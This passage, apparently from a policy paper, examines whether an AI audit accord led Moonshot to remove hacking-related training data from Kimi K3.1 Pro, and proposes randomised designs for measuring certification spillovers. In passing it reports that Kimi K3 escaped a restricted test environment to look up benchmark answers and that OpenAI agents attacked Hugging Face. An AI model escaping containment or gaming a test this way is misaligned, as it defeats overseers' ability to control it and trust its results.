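*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent of tasks on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the new model solved 81.0 per cent. An evaluator comparing the two scores could easily misread the change and conclude that Moonshot had become much less cautious about hacking.

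Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 whose later training used far more computing power, which improved its skills in all areas. Moonshot also trained a similar version without the precautions, and it solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks. Removing the data therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points and doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

This comparison isolates the effect of removing the data. It can't reveal why Moonshot removed it, because there is no second Moonshot in a world without the accord. Several other events could have influenced the decision:

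- In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which gave it a reason to appear responsible.
- In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and fear of AI hacking grew.
- In August Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.
- In mid-October China proposed its export controls.

The events of July and August fit the timing best. Moonshot had to remove the data before or during the training it affected, and training on this scale would probably have begun before the end of September. The Chinese proposal therefore probably came too late to be the cause, unless Moonshot knew about it in advance.

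Moonshot's own explanation was that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Removing training data would not satisfy the accord's requirements for audits or board oversight. Moonshot would also count as slightly exposed, so if the accord had changed its behavior, one would expect Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere to have changed theirs at least as much.

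The stated aim could still produce a spillover in future. If certification limited the hacking skills of the leading closed models, the frontier would advance more slowly, and a developer that had promised not to extend it would have to limit its own models sooner. It is unclear whether Moonshot would keep the promise under those conditions.

Records of when Moonshot decided to remove the data would be the most direct evidence. A decision made in August would rule out the signing as the cause, while messages from American customers asking about the accord would support the signing as the cause. Without such records, the case is one change at one company, which an observer noticed only because it happened. Even if an evaluator had picked Moonshot in advance as the one highly exposed company among eight outsiders, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/8.

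### Designs that would give stronger evidence

The contrast effect is the easiest route to test because the experiment requires only buyers to take part. Researchers could show several hundred purchasing managers the same proposal from an uncertified start-up. Half the managers, chosen at random, would see it beside a proposal from a certified rival, and the rest would see it beside the same rival's proposal without the certificate. If the first group rated the start-up lower or offered it less money, the rival's certificate would be the cause. Managers might choose differently when spending real money, so a large buyer could run the same experiment in the early rounds of its own purchasing.

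The shortage of auditors also makes a randomised study possible. Suppose 12 small developers apply for subsidised audits and the auditors can take four each quarter. A lottery is a fair way to decide the order. Before the draw, the evaluator would list each non-applicant's closest competitors among the applicants. Some non-applicants would then face audited rivals earlier than others by chance.

For each of the 495 possible draws, the evaluator can work out which outsiders would have faced an audited rival and what result the comparison would have given. This is the same permutation test as before, but now a real lottery justifies treating the groupings as equally likely. Outsiders with many competitors among the applicants are more likely to have a rival audited early, so the evaluator should compare outsiders that had the same chance of this. The design still has two problems. Applicants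 may start to improve while they wait, and once all 12 have had their audits, no comparison group is left, so the design would miss any effect that took longer than about six months.

Connecticut could use such a lottery in its pilot, which starts in October 2027, if more developers apply than its verification organizations can handle. Governments could also introduce an audit requirement for suppliers one department at a time, in random order. Developers that sell to the early departments would face the requirement first, so researchers could test how far its effects spread to those developers' other products and customers.

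The best design would randomise whole markets, because spillovers happen within them. For example, a study could cover 20 markets for specialised AI products, such as legal research or medical note-taking, with eight small companies in each. In ten markets chosen at random, it would offer half of the companies a free audit, and a certificate if they passed. It would make no offers in the other ten. Comparing the companies without an offer in the first ten markets with all companies in the other ten would measure the spillover. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten markets, so the small number of groupings would no longer be a problem.

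This experiment would work only for companies that build products on other developers' models, since the frontier developers all compete in one market. These companies have different customers, budgets and risks from frontier developers, so the size of the effect might not carry over to the frontier. The 40 audits would cost $18 million at the $450,000 midpoint of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit, although an audit of a small company's single product should be much cheaper. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public research on the quality of audits, and the same funders could pay for this experiment.
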